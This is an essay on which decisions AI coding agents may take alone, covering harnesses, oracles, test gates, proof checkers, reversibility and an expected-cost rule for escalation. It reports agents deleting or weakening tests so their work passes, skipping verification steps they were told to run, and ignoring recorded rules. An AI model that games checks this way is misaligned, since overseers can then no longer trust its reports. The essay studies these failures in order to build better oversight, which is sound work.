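# Which decisions AI coding agents can make alone and which need a person

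## What a coding agent decides, and what can check it

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing code, running commands and reporting back, until it decides a task is done. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) are among the best known. Programmers adopted them quickly. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 15 to 20% of GitHub projects had adopted an agent to some extent in 2025.

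A single instruction to a coding agent leaves it many decisions to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A classifier sorted the decisions in each session into planning (the goal, the general approach and the standard for calling the work finished) and execution (details such as the files to edit, the code itself and the commands). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the execution decisions. These shares are rough, since the classifier was itself a model reading transcripts, but they still leave many decisions that no person made, and someone has to settle which of those can stand without a person's review.

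### The loop, and the software around the model

A coding agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as "read a file" or "run a shell command". The model replies with either a tool request or a final message. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that this repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, at which point control returns to the person.

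Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In its last message, the model reports that it has fixed the bug.

That last message is the agent's own account of its work. The loop ends when the model makes no more requests, so an agent that skipped the second test run could have ended with the same sentence. UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, cite an experiment in which the software company LangChain kept the model fixed and changed only the software around it. The score on 89 command-line tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The original agent would write a solution, reread it, decide it looked fine and stop. Requiring the agent to run a check instead of rereading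 its code contributed more to the improvement than any of LangChain's other changes.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and finds the same seven subsystems in each, in some form. One subsystem handles safety and permissions. It determines which commands the harness runs immediately, which it asks the user about first, and which it refuses. The size of this subsystem varies widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about a hundred lines, has only limits on cost and number of steps, while Codex combines policy rules, a second model that reviews requests, and restrictions that the operating system enforces.

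The harness can stop the model because the model only produces requests in text, and nothing changes on disk until the harness carries them out. If the harness blocks a request, it returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call. The model then usually tries another way or reports that it could not proceed.

Codex mainly uses two settings to control what the agent can do without a person. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which limits what commands can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. By default, the sandbox keeps the network off and confines writing to the workspace, which is roughly the project's folder. Within those limits, the agent reads, edits and runs commands without asking. According to Bolin, however, the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, so a tool that connects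 the agent to an outside service has to enforce its own limits. Codex does ask for approval when the makers of such a tool have labelled a call as destructive, but this safeguard depends on their labels being correct.

### Design choices and outside actions

Debates about how much autonomy to give an agent often conflate design choices with outside actions. A design choice determines what the code should do or how its parts fit together. An outside action, such as deleting customer records, deploying a release or sending an email, has effects beyond the workspace.

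Harnesses are built to catch outside actions, which show up as commands or tool calls that a rule can match. A design choice usually shows up as an ordinary edit to a file in the workspace, which the default settings allow. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who is building a website to manage conference papers and asks an agent to control who can see what. The agent writes a long plan, one line of which says that authors should not learn who reviewed their paper. The programmer accepts the plan without noticing that there was a choice to make, or that the agent chose single-blind review, in which reviewers still see the authors' names. Rules that match commands could miss this choice, because every command in the session could be harmless.

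Larger choices can go unnoticed in the same way. Agents select frameworks, set up infrastructure and connect services, often in seconds. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecture Without Architects* that these are architectural decisions, but almost nobody reviews them as such.

Conversely, a faultless script for clearing out old test orders can do great damage if the agent runs it against the live shop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* notes that the harness saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so that the user can go back, but that no such copy exists for databases, outside services or deployments. A permission prompt is some help here but little help with the conference website, because a person who approves the command "run the tests" is not deciding anything about blind review.

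### What could show a decision wrong

Grounding is anything outside the agent's own opinion that could show that a decision is wrong. Its three main forms, from strongest to weakest, are an oracle, a test gate and a written rule.

An oracle is a source, independent of the agent, that gives the correct output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To know whether that is correct, a tester needs an oracle, such as a printed calendar for 1900.

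For most real programs no such calendar exists, and testers use substitutes that vary in quality. Mughal and Bilal sort these into seven sources, according to what a tester would cite to defend a verdict. One source is the model's own knowledge, which cannot serve as an oracle for an agent's work because it is not independent of the agent. Independence is also a matter of degree, so a reference program that other people developed separately is better evidence than agreement among several versions that the same model wrote. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system that AI wrote in full, similarly recommends checking the work against a reference implementation while one exists, and against code the agent did not write. It adds that the checking equipment can also be at fault, so when a check fails, the first step is to find out whether the instrument can observe anything at all.

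A test gate is a fixed set of automatic checks that a change must pass before it goes further. For example, a repository may block every merge until its whole test suite passes. A gate catches only the defects its tests cover, and unit tests that an agent writes cover only what the agent thought of. In *TinyMonOS*, the test that started the complete operating system caught defects that the narrower compiler tests didn't cover.

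A written rule is a decision the team has already made and recorded, which the agent applies to new cases. One example is a line in the project's AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that agents read at the start of a session, requiring every date to be stored in universal time. A rule that someone only typed into the conversation can be lost, because Claude Code summarises a long conversation when it runs out of room, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may disappear in the process. A rule in a file lasts, but once it is out of date it will mislead the agent in every later session.

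All three can show that the agent is wrong, but only if the agent frames the question so that the result could count against its decision. A falsifiable test is a check, stated before the result is known, that a wrong decision would fail. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a programmer suspects that a search page shows old results because of a cache, a store of earlier answers. The test is to run the same search with the cache switched off. If the old result still appears, the diagnosis is wrong. The new result appears, which supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it. Asking the agent to "confirm" the diagnosis would have tested very little, because agreeing is the easiest response. The slides also advise people to name the evidence that will decide acceptance before the edits start, because someone who liked the plan tends to like the result.

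*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) studies a set of instructions that require an agent to state a severe test for each claim. If a claim fails its test, the agent may not adjust the claim to rescue it. If no oracle exists for the test, the agent must abstain and write down a question that names the oracle it would need.

That is close to escalation, in which the agent stops and hands a decision to a person, along with what that person needs to make it. For instance, *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) sets out a scheme for regulated industries in which an agent facing a strategic change halts before it generates any code, and a person reviews the proposed approach, modifies it if necessary and approves it. An ordinary permission prompt usually falls short of escalation because it only shows a command for the person to approve or reject.

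### Six decisions in one task

Suppose a shop asks an agent to replace the old code that calculates its prices and to add discount codes. This task involves at least six decisions.

(a) *Whether to round prices as the old code did.* A $4.05 item at half price comes to $2.025, which one common convention rounds to $2.03 and another to $2.02. The shop wants its prices to stay the same. The old program still runs, so the agent can use it as an oracle by running thousands of past orders through both versions and comparing the prices. This comparison can't show whether the old rounding was a mistake.

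(b) *How to keep existing features working.* Refunds, gift cards and invoices all depend on the pricing code. The shop has tests for them, and its repository rejects any change that fails a test.

(c) *Which format to use for errors.* When a customer enters an expired code, the program has to return an error message. The repository's AGENTS.md specifies the format, so the agent only has to recognise that the rule applies.

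(d) *Whether a customer may combine two codes.* Suppose a customer has a $100 order, a code for 10% off and a code for $20 off. If only the better code counts, the customer pays $80. If both count, the customer pays $70 when the percentage comes off first and $72 when the $20 comes off first. Each version runs without error, and any tests the agent writes for the version it picked will pass. Nothing in the repository indicates which one is right. The shop's owner could probably decide in a minute if asked.

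(e) *Whether the new structure can carry later tax rules.* The shop expects to sell abroad in a year or two. If the agent scatters the price arithmetic across ten files, every feature may work today, but the tax rules may be very hard to add later. There is some evidence that (b) and (e) can have different answers. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports three trials in which the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a full list of required features and no guidance on structure. It built a working program that covered every required route, but with a flat design in which everything shared one data store. The overall judge score averaged 5.08, against 8.42 in three trials where the model also had a short prose description of the architecture. The trials were few, but the research reviewed in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) also suggests that passing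 tests is weak evidence that a change respects a project's design constraints.

(f) *Whether to run a migration on the live database.* The new code stores prices as whole cents, so a script, called a migration, has to convert every price already in the database. Writing the script is a design choice, and the agent can test it on a copy of the data. Running it on the live database is the only outside action among the six decisions.

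There are four rival ways to divide these decisions between the agent and somebody else. The first leaves the agent any decision that an oracle, a test gate or a written rule could show to be wrong. *Soei* (2026) proposes a version in which agents gain more autonomy only as verified evidence about their work accumulates. The second divides decisions by the harm that could follow. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, for example, sets the amount of human oversight by the impact of a change and how easily someone could reverse it. The third relies on a person's approval, as in Claude Code's manual mode, where the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. The fourth leaves that approval to a second model. For Codex, OpenAI has built a separate agent that grades each request to act outside the sandbox.

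## The case for letting checks decide

Many people who would let checks decide, and send an agent's other decisions to a person, have built something large with agents. Their argument starts from what a language model does. *Constrain the Agent, Not the User* (Nadeau, 2026), written for the research group of the software company Autodesk, argues that a language model proposes a plausible continuation of its input, which may mean something else. A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run, preserves the meaning of what it translates. Nadeau is replying to a common argument that, because hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, perhaps nobody needs to read a coding agent's either.

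Nadeau would rather give an agent "something concrete to answer to" than follow the common advice to go slowly, split the work into small pieces and write detailed instructions. Nadeau thinks that advice gives up much of what makes an agent worth having. With checks in place, a wrong proposal does little harm, because a check rejects it and the agent tries again. The person spends less time supervising and more time building checks.

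How much the agent may decide alone then depends on how good those checks are. It may decide more with an oracle than with a test gate, and more with a test gate than with a written rule, but each kind of check fails in a different way.

### Oracles: a program that already works

In early 2026, a team of agents wrote a compiler for the C programming language without anyone approving their individual changes. Carlini describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran without internet access in separate containers, which isolate programs from the rest of the machine. Carlini switched the permission prompts off, and a script started a new session whenever an agent finished one. The agents chose their own tasks, and each wrote a small file to a shared folder to stop others from taking the same task. Over two weeks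 and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three families of processor.

Carlini put most of the effort into tests and feedback. An agent working alone solves whatever problem the checks define, so if the checks are wrong, it solves the wrong problem.

Ordinary test suites were enough at first, because each agent could take a different failing test. The kernel was harder. It is one enormous program, and when it failed to work, nothing indicated which of its files the new compiler had mistranslated. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini's solution was to use GCC, a long-established C compiler, as an oracle:

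1. The test program picks most of the kernel's files at random and compiles them with GCC. The agents' compiler handles the remaining files.
2. It builds a kernel from the mixture and tries to run it.
3. If the kernel works, the bug is not in the files that the agents' compiler handled.
4. If the kernel fails, the test program recompiles some of those files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down where the bug is.

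Suppose one file out of 100 is at fault. If each round rules out half of the remaining files, seven rounds are enough to find it. The agents could also fix different bugs in different files at the same time. The method assumes that a file can be at fault on its own, but some files failed only in combination with another, and Carlini needed a further search to find those pairs.

With this oracle, the agents could settle many internal questions that no person looked at, because Carlini had fixed only a few features of the design. But the comparison only covers whether the compiled program works. Even with every optimisation on, the agents' compiler produces slower code than GCC does with its optimisations off. On one family of processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' version came to more than 60, so their compiler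 uses GCC for this stage, which Carlini calls cheating. A test that only starts the kernel would still pass with GCC doing this part.

The comparison also doesn't measure how well the compiler is designed. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) summarises a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, but concluded that design and stewardship become more important as agents take over implementation.

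Nadeau's own project was an emulator, a program that imitates hardware, for an old games console. It had to reproduce three chips and the connection between them with exact timing. Nadeau had started writing it by hand and expected to need a year. Nadeau extracted the relevant parts of an older emulator and gave the agent a way to call them, so that it could compare every behaviour it implemented with the older program's. The agent completed the sound and graphics chips with minimal supervision.

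A written specification would have been a poor substitute for the older program. Nadeau borrows the example of an instruction to alert an engineer if a server is down or slow and it is during business hours. This could mean that nobody gets an alert outside business hours, or that a server that is down always triggers one and only a slow server has to wait. The console's behaviour depended on dozens of rules like this, and a specification that resolved them all would have been as detailed as a second emulator. The agent can settle such a question by running the older program, even if nobody had thought of the question before.

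The same project also shows that an agent can skip a check when it is optional. Nadeau asked the agent to explain machine code for a 1970s processor, and it invented explanations. Nadeau then connected it to a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, and told it to treat each explanation as a hypothesis and test it. The explanations became much better, but some were still wrong. The instruction to test was only in the prompt, and the agent had skipped it in places. Nadeau concludes that such a requirement works better when the harness enforces it.

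### Oracles when no reference exists

Many projects have no older program to compare with. *TinyMonOS*, the paper on the AI-written operating system, distinguishes oracles by what they need in advance. An expected-output oracle needs someone to write down the right answer. A differential oracle needs a reference program, such as GCC or the older emulator. A fixed-point oracle needs neither, because it applies the system to itself and checks that the result stays the same.

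TinyMonOS checked its compiler, which is written in C, with a fixed-point test. GCC compiled the compiler's source to make a first version, which compiled the same source to make a second. The second then compiled it to make a third, and the second and third had to be byte-for-byte identical. A compiler could pass this test and still mistranslate features that its own source never uses, so the agent also built the whole operating system with it and tested the result.

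The agent ran its scripted oracles 125 times in the project, and 23 runs failed, which suggests that the oracles were detecting problems. An analysis of the full transcript found 113 defects in the system, 45 of which had produced no error message. In one case, the compiler confused the code for a backspace with the letter b, so typing "build" left "uild" on the screen. Nothing crashed, but the test caught the defect because it compared the text on the screen with the expected text.

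Some defects also go unnoticed because their effects cancel out in tests. The agent's tools mistranslated a multiplication that programs used to find their place in a list. Programs used the same wrong formula for writing and reading, so every test that wrote a list and read it back passed. The defect appeared only when a program read a list that Linux had written.

Another 12 defects were in the oracles. The worst made oracles report success after a failure, for example when a command printed "IDENTICAL" even though an earlier step had gone wrong. *TinyMonOS* therefore recommends counting a missing verdict as a failure and trying each oracle once on a system known to work.

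The person in this project did very little. Half of the 28 prompts were nudges of three words or fewer, such as "go". The person also answered eight multiple-choice questions from the agent, choosing the option it recommended in seven of them. This was one session with one model, so it shows that such a project can succeed, but not how often.

In the pricing example, decision (a), whether to round prices as the old code did, belongs in this tier. The agent can check its results against the old program, so it can choose any internal arithmetic that produces the same prices. However, past orders may not be enough to test rounding. If the shop never sold a $4.05 item at half price, its records might contain no order where the two rounding conventions differ, and even 10,000 matching prices wouldn't show whether the new code rounds as the old code did. The agent can fill this gap by inventing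 orders whose prices end in half a cent before rounding and running them through the old program too. It can't do the same for discount codes, because the old program doesn't have them.

### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every input, not only the ones somebody runs in a comparison. The programmer or the agent states a property in a formal language, for example that a function always returns the largest number in a list, and supplies a proof that the code has it. A proof checker then goes through the proof mechanically and rejects it if there is a gap, regardless of how confident or fluent the agent sounds.

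Formal verification used to take too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they would also cover mistakes the compiler introduced.

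Each proof establishes a particular property, which can be narrow. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a strong guarantee about one kind of fault, but it does not show that the library calculates the right answers.

A property can also be so weak that it guarantees almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification contains a condition named "MaxCorrect" that only requires the result to be zero or more. The function returns 0 for every list, including 5, 3 and 7. The checker accepts the proof because 0 meets that condition.

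Vempaty and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier system for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted did not state any condition that the result had to meet. This is partly by design, because the earlier system relied on example tests that the checker assumed to be true. Still, a team that saw only the 99.1% could easily mistake it for a measure of correctness.

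In a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which rejects any proof that does not refer to a separately written specification. The programs also had to pass the examples in the problem description. Even so, 11.48% of the verified programs on one set of problems and 14.82% on another failed tests that the system had not been given. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, though some of the failures could have others, such as errors in the tests.

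So a proof checker does not remove the need to decide what the code should do. The shop could have its agent prove that no order total is ever negative, and the proof would cover every possible order, but a program that set every total to zero would also pass.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this has become the main difficulty now that proofs are easy to produce. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of work and so has an interest in the claim, but the experiments above support it. They also distinguish finding bugs from showing that code is correct. When the head of Claude Code had a model formalise part of Anthropic's software, it led to 16 sets of bug fixes, which was useful but did not establish that the rest was correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but does not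 feel much more confident in a system after hearing that it has been formally verified.

Vempaty and colleagues recommend testing the property itself by turning it into a small program and running it on answers known to be wrong. If the program accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, the property is too weak, and the proof should not count for much.

### Test gates

Most teams have no reference program or formal specification, but they do have tests. The *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, which the code-hosting company GitLab wrote for its engineers, gives as its first principle never to ask an agent to build a feature without a failing test. In the pricing example, somebody would write a test that enters an expired discount code and expects an error. The test fails at first because the old program has no discount codes. A test that passed before the agent started could not show whether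 the feature had been built. The failing test gives the agent a definition of "done" that does not depend on its own opinion.

GitLab also advises its engineers to enforce rules through continuous integration, in which a server runs a team's checks on every proposed change. In GitLab's view, a rule that an agent can break without failing these checks may as well not exist. When an agent writes bad code, GitLab tells engineers to add a check, or a document to the repository, before they try a better prompt, because the prompt would help only in that session.

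Such checks can cover more than whether a feature works. GitLab's examples include:

- a test that fails if the code that stores data depends on the code that handles web requests
- a rule that blocks code which catches an error and then does nothing about it
- a test that compares the format of each response with a written description
- a scan for passwords and other secrets.

The first of these enforces a design choice, which suggests that some architectural decisions can move into this tier once a person has made them.

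Carlini added a gate of this kind late in the C compiler project, after agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones. The gate let the agents check that new work did not damage existing code, but it did not make the model more capable. When Carlini tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, fixes still frequently broke something else.

An agent can also pass a check by weakening it. GitLab describes agents that delete tests to make the rest pass, and recommends a check that fails if the number of tests falls. This is sensible but easy to defeat, because the count stays the same if an agent replaces a demanding test with a trivial one. GitLab's sample script also skips the comparison if the file with the earlier count is missing, so an agent could pass by deleting that file. If a check is to justify giving an agent much autonomy, the agent should not be able to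 edit it.

One remedy is to keep some tests hidden from the agent. An agent that can read every test may write code that fits those tests and little else, while hidden tests check behaviour it could not prepare for. Hidden tests revealed the failures that Vempaty and colleagues found in programs that had already passed a proof checker and the visible examples. Hidden tests become less useful with use, because an agent that sees the details of each failure and tries again will eventually fit its code to those tests as well.

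A test suite, hidden or not, may be too weak to catch much, and passing tests don't show whether it is. Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects faults. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the suite. If a test fails, the suite can detect that fault. If every test passes, the suite probably has a gap. The tool repeats this for hundreds or thousands of changes and reports the share that the suite caught. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them, and someone may have to review the uncaught changes by hand. As with feeding wrong answers to a formal specification, the check has to reject something bad before anyone can rely on its approval.

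Checks are well suited to decision (b), how to keep the shop's existing features working. The agent may reorganise the pricing code as it likes, as long as the tests for refunds, gift cards and invoices still pass. Before relying on those tests, the shop could delete the line that returns money to a gift card after a refund and run the suite. If all the tests pass, an agent could make the same mistake and nobody would notice until a customer complained. GitLab suggests filling such gaps with characterisation tests, which record what the code does now. An agent can write them, but GitLab has a person review them before the refactoring begins. This review matters because an agent that misunderstood the code would write tests that preserve the misunderstanding.

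In GitLab's workflow, a change that passes the gate still needs a person's review before it can be merged. The gate lets the agent make repeated attempts without interruption, and GitLab advises people to stay out of this cycle because they are the slowest part of it. In the playbook's most striking example, four engineers on an internal project merged 259 changes in two weeks to a codebase of 135,000 lines, 95% of it AI-generated. GitLab credits the checks and documents in place from the first day, but there was no comparison project without them, so it is hard to say how much of the speed they explain.

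However many good checks there are, an agent can pass them all and still not do what the person asked for.

### Written rules

Some decisions have no test but have a recorded answer. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes how a team at Salesforce learned to separate these from decisions that need a person. The team was using agents to work on a tool for designing mobile apps. In the first version of its process, agents sent nearly every open question to an engineer, including which command ran the tests, whether a component already existed and which naming convention applied. The answers were all in the repository, so the engineers were looking up information the agents could have found themselves.

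The team then divided the questions into lookups and judgements. Lookups are questions someone can answer from the code, documentation, tests or version history. Judgements are questions that searching can't settle, such as which design users would prefer or whether it is acceptable to break compatibility with an older version. Agents handle lookups and must cite their evidence, while people handle judgements.

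In Pandey's example, the team wanted a control that let users disconnect a property, such as a label, from the data field that supplied its value. The agents learned from the repository how the tool stored these connections, which existing menu to reuse and how "undo" worked. A person had to decide only whether disconnecting a value that was part fixed text and part data should clear everything or keep the fixed text, because no file could settle that. They chose to clear everything. A second piece of work needed no human decision.

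Lookup goes wrong when an agent makes up an answer. Language models can write convincing plans around files and functions that do not exist, so at Salesforce a second agent checks each plan for imagined dependencies. The team also turns each requirement into a test, confirms that the test fails for the expected reason, and keeps a table that links every requirement to the code and tests that support it. At the end, several agents review the work. Another agent, acting as judge, may overturn a pass but not a fail, so a persuasive argument cannot make up for missing evidence.

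A subtler mistake is to treat a question that needs judgement as one the agent can look up. The person's decision about the fixed text contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification. An agent that accepted the draft as evidence could have found the wrong answer there and cited the draft as its source. Pandey does not report how often agents misclassify questions like this, and two successful features give little indication.

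Agents also don't always follow rules that are on record. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which users had corrected a coding agent, and tested six models on 19 later tasks where the same preferences applied. The models complied with 31.6% of the preferences when they had no access to the rules, 55.0% when given all the rules, and 54.0% when given only the relevant ones. Compliance rose to 70.1% when each rule specified when it applied and how to check it, and the system used those checks while the agent worked. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan and then did something else. This fits Nadeau's experience that agents sidestep instructions in a prompt.

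TellOnce is also the name of the system that Zhou and colleagues built to turn corrections into checks. It handles each rule in one of four ways:

- If compliance is a simple matter of fact and the rule has no exceptions, an ordinary program checks it.
- If the rule needs interpretation, a language model checks it against evidence from the session.
- If the rule is clear but the system can't produce a reliable check, the agent sees the rule as guidance and nothing checks it.
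- If the meaning of the rule is unclear, the system leaves it inactive.

Before a check goes into use, the system writes examples that comply with the rule, examples that violate it and examples the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended labels. If the two sets of labels disagree, or the check gives the wrong result on any example, the system revises the check, up to three times.

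A check returns "satisfied", "violated", "not applicable" or "unknown". "Unknown" means the evidence was insufficient, and Zhou and colleagues do not count it as compliance. For example, a rule might require the agent to tell the user about any test it skipped. If the session log is incomplete, the checker can't determine whether the agent skipped one, and a system with only "pass" and "fail" would have to guess. When the result is "unknown", the harness can look for more evidence or ask a person.

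A test rarely has this problem, because whoever wrote it has already done the interpreting. It runs particular code on a particular input and compares the result with a particular value. A rule is more general, so somebody has to decide whether it covers a new case, whether an exception applies and what the words mean there. If a language model makes that decision, its verdict is weaker evidence than a failed test, even if a different model wrote the code. TellOnce's results are also far from perfect. On one benchmark, agents using it with GPT-5.6 Sol still violated 39.2% of applicable preferences, compared with 81.5% for the best rival method.

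Decision (c), which format to use for errors, shows both the strength and the limits of this tier. Since the format is on record, asking the shop's owner would waste time. The shop could also add a test that rejects errors in any other format, which would move the decision up to the test gate. But suppose a customer enters a valid code that makes no difference because everything in the basket is already at its lowest permitted price. The format rule doesn't cover whether this is an error at all, and an agent that has found the rule may not notice the gap.

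### Autonomy that depends on a record

So far, whether an agent can make a decision alone has depended on the check available for that decision. *Soei* applies the same idea to the agent's whole record, with five levels of permission that an agent earns separately for each class of task.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Applies every change | None |
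| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approves the agent's steps | A record of which edits succeeded, and of how much work ended without a check |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval at each step | Reviews only work that failed a check or had none | A check behind every claim of completion, or a warning that there was none |
| L3 | Run several sessions and agents that build on one another's work | Audits a sample | A traceable history for every hand-over, and a high share of claims that checks support |
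| L4 | Merge and release software within a set policy | Sets the policy and reviews the audit | Signed records, results confirmed by an oracle, and automatic withdrawal if performance falls |

The scheme also automatically moves an agent down a level if a new version of its model leaves more work unchecked than the old one did, or does worse when it repeats earlier tasks. This addresses a weakness in any permission based on past performance, since the model behind a familiar product can change overnight.

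The levels are a proposal, and published schemes differ. GitLab's levels run from 1, autocomplete, to 5, where people set only the architecture and the standard of quality. GitLab ties progress to the state of the repository and requires solid automatic checks, documentation, tests and review practices before a team moves beyond level 1. In *Soei*, progress depends on the agent's results. A team might reasonably want both conditions, since a repository can have excellent tests and a poor agent, or a good agent and hardly any tests.

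The data in *Soei* suggest that ordinary use is far from the higher levels. They come from 45 sessions of one developer using one product, GitHub Copilot in VS Code. After correcting for classifier errors, *Soei* estimates that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit. The margin of error is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%. A check supported only 42.2% of the to-do list items that the agent marked as complete after editing, compared with a proposed target of at least 95% for L3.

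Even these figures may make the agent look better than it is, because the prototype can detect that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts in the agent's favour. *Soei* lists this as the first thing to fix. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests, and most of the others were running the changed program or looking at a page in the browser. Such checks can catch a crash, but the silent defects in TinyMonOS showed that they can miss a great deal unless somebody has stated the correct output. The scheme would also need a set of standard tasks with known answers to promote or demote anything, and the prototype does not have one yet.

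## The case for letting consequences decide

In the pricing example, the agent can test its migration script on a copy of the shop's database any number of times. Each test makes a mistake on the live database less likely but doesn't reduce the damage a mistake would do.

People who would let consequences decide start from how much harm a mistake would do. They would let an agent make a decision that is quite likely to be wrong if someone could fix it in a minute, but would have it ask about one that is almost certainly right if an error could ruin the company. The harm depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the mistake (reversibility) and on how many systems or people it affects (reach).

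### Reversibility and reach

Suppose an agent renames a function in 40 files and gets it wrong. The project is under version control, which keeps every committed version, so one command restores the old files. The agent was probably also working on a separate branch, so no customer ran the faulty code.

Now suppose the agent deletes the shop's database. A database normally holds only the current data, so the shop can't recover it without a backup. A backup from last night lacks today's orders. Customers also notice at once because the shop has stopped working.

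Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a default policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify a person |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget a person approved earlier |
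| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to write it back without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The rename meets all three conditions. An email to customers doesn't, even if the shop keeps a copy of what it sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much.

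Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing a mistake works. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased both changes. A merge, which compared the saved copy with the later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both changes were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged, so a person would have had to resolve the conflict. In another test, the agent created a database table and a user later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but also destroyed the new row.

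Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undoing fails. They do support the paper's conclusion that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

People can also disagree about which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI's help. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences were over whether an outsider might have seen the change, which depends on where a team uses the tool.

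An action's reach, meaning how many people it affects, is separate from its reversibility. An agent that deletes a throwaway test database can't undo the deletion, but it affects no one. A wrong price on the shop's front page takes a minute to correct, but hundreds of customers may already have paid it.

### The expected-cost rule

Reversibility and reach both affect the loss if a mistake goes through. A simple rule compares that loss with the cost of asking a person. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong decision goes through, *c* the cost of asking, and *r* the share of wrong decisions that the person catches.

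1. If the agent acts alone, the average cost is *pL*.
2. If it asks, it pays *c* every time. The person misses a share 1 − *r* of the errors, so the average cost is *c* + (1 − *r*)*pL*.
3. Asking is cheaper when *c* + (1 − *r*)*pL* is less than *pL*. Subtracting (1 − *r*)*pL* from both sides leaves *c* < *rpL*.

The agent should therefore ask when *rpL*, the loss that a review prevents on average, is greater than the cost of the review.

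The idea is much older than coding agents. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the standard cost-loss model to a 1977 paper by Murphy and applies it to when an AI's answer should be sent for review. If the reviewer catches every error, *r* is 1 and the agent should ask whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states this rule in terms of confidence. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version for reviewers who miss some errors.

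The three decisions below show how the rule works, assuming that asking a person costs $15, or perhaps ten minutes of a programmer's time. The figures are invented, except for the catch rate of 0.136.

| Decision | *p* | *L* | *r* | *rpL* | Cost of acting alone | Cost of asking | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function | 0.05 | $100 | 0.8 | $4 | $5 | $16 | Act |
| Migrate the live database | 0.02 | $50,000 | 0.8 | $800 | $1,000 | $215 | Ask |
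| Change how shipping is charged | 0.05 | $1,500 | 0.8 | $60 | $75 | $30 | Ask |
| The same shipping change, with a weaker reviewer | 0.05 | $1,500 | 0.136 | about $10 | $75 | about $80 | Act |

The migration needs a person, even though it is less likely to go wrong than the rename, because a mistake in it would cost 500 times as much.

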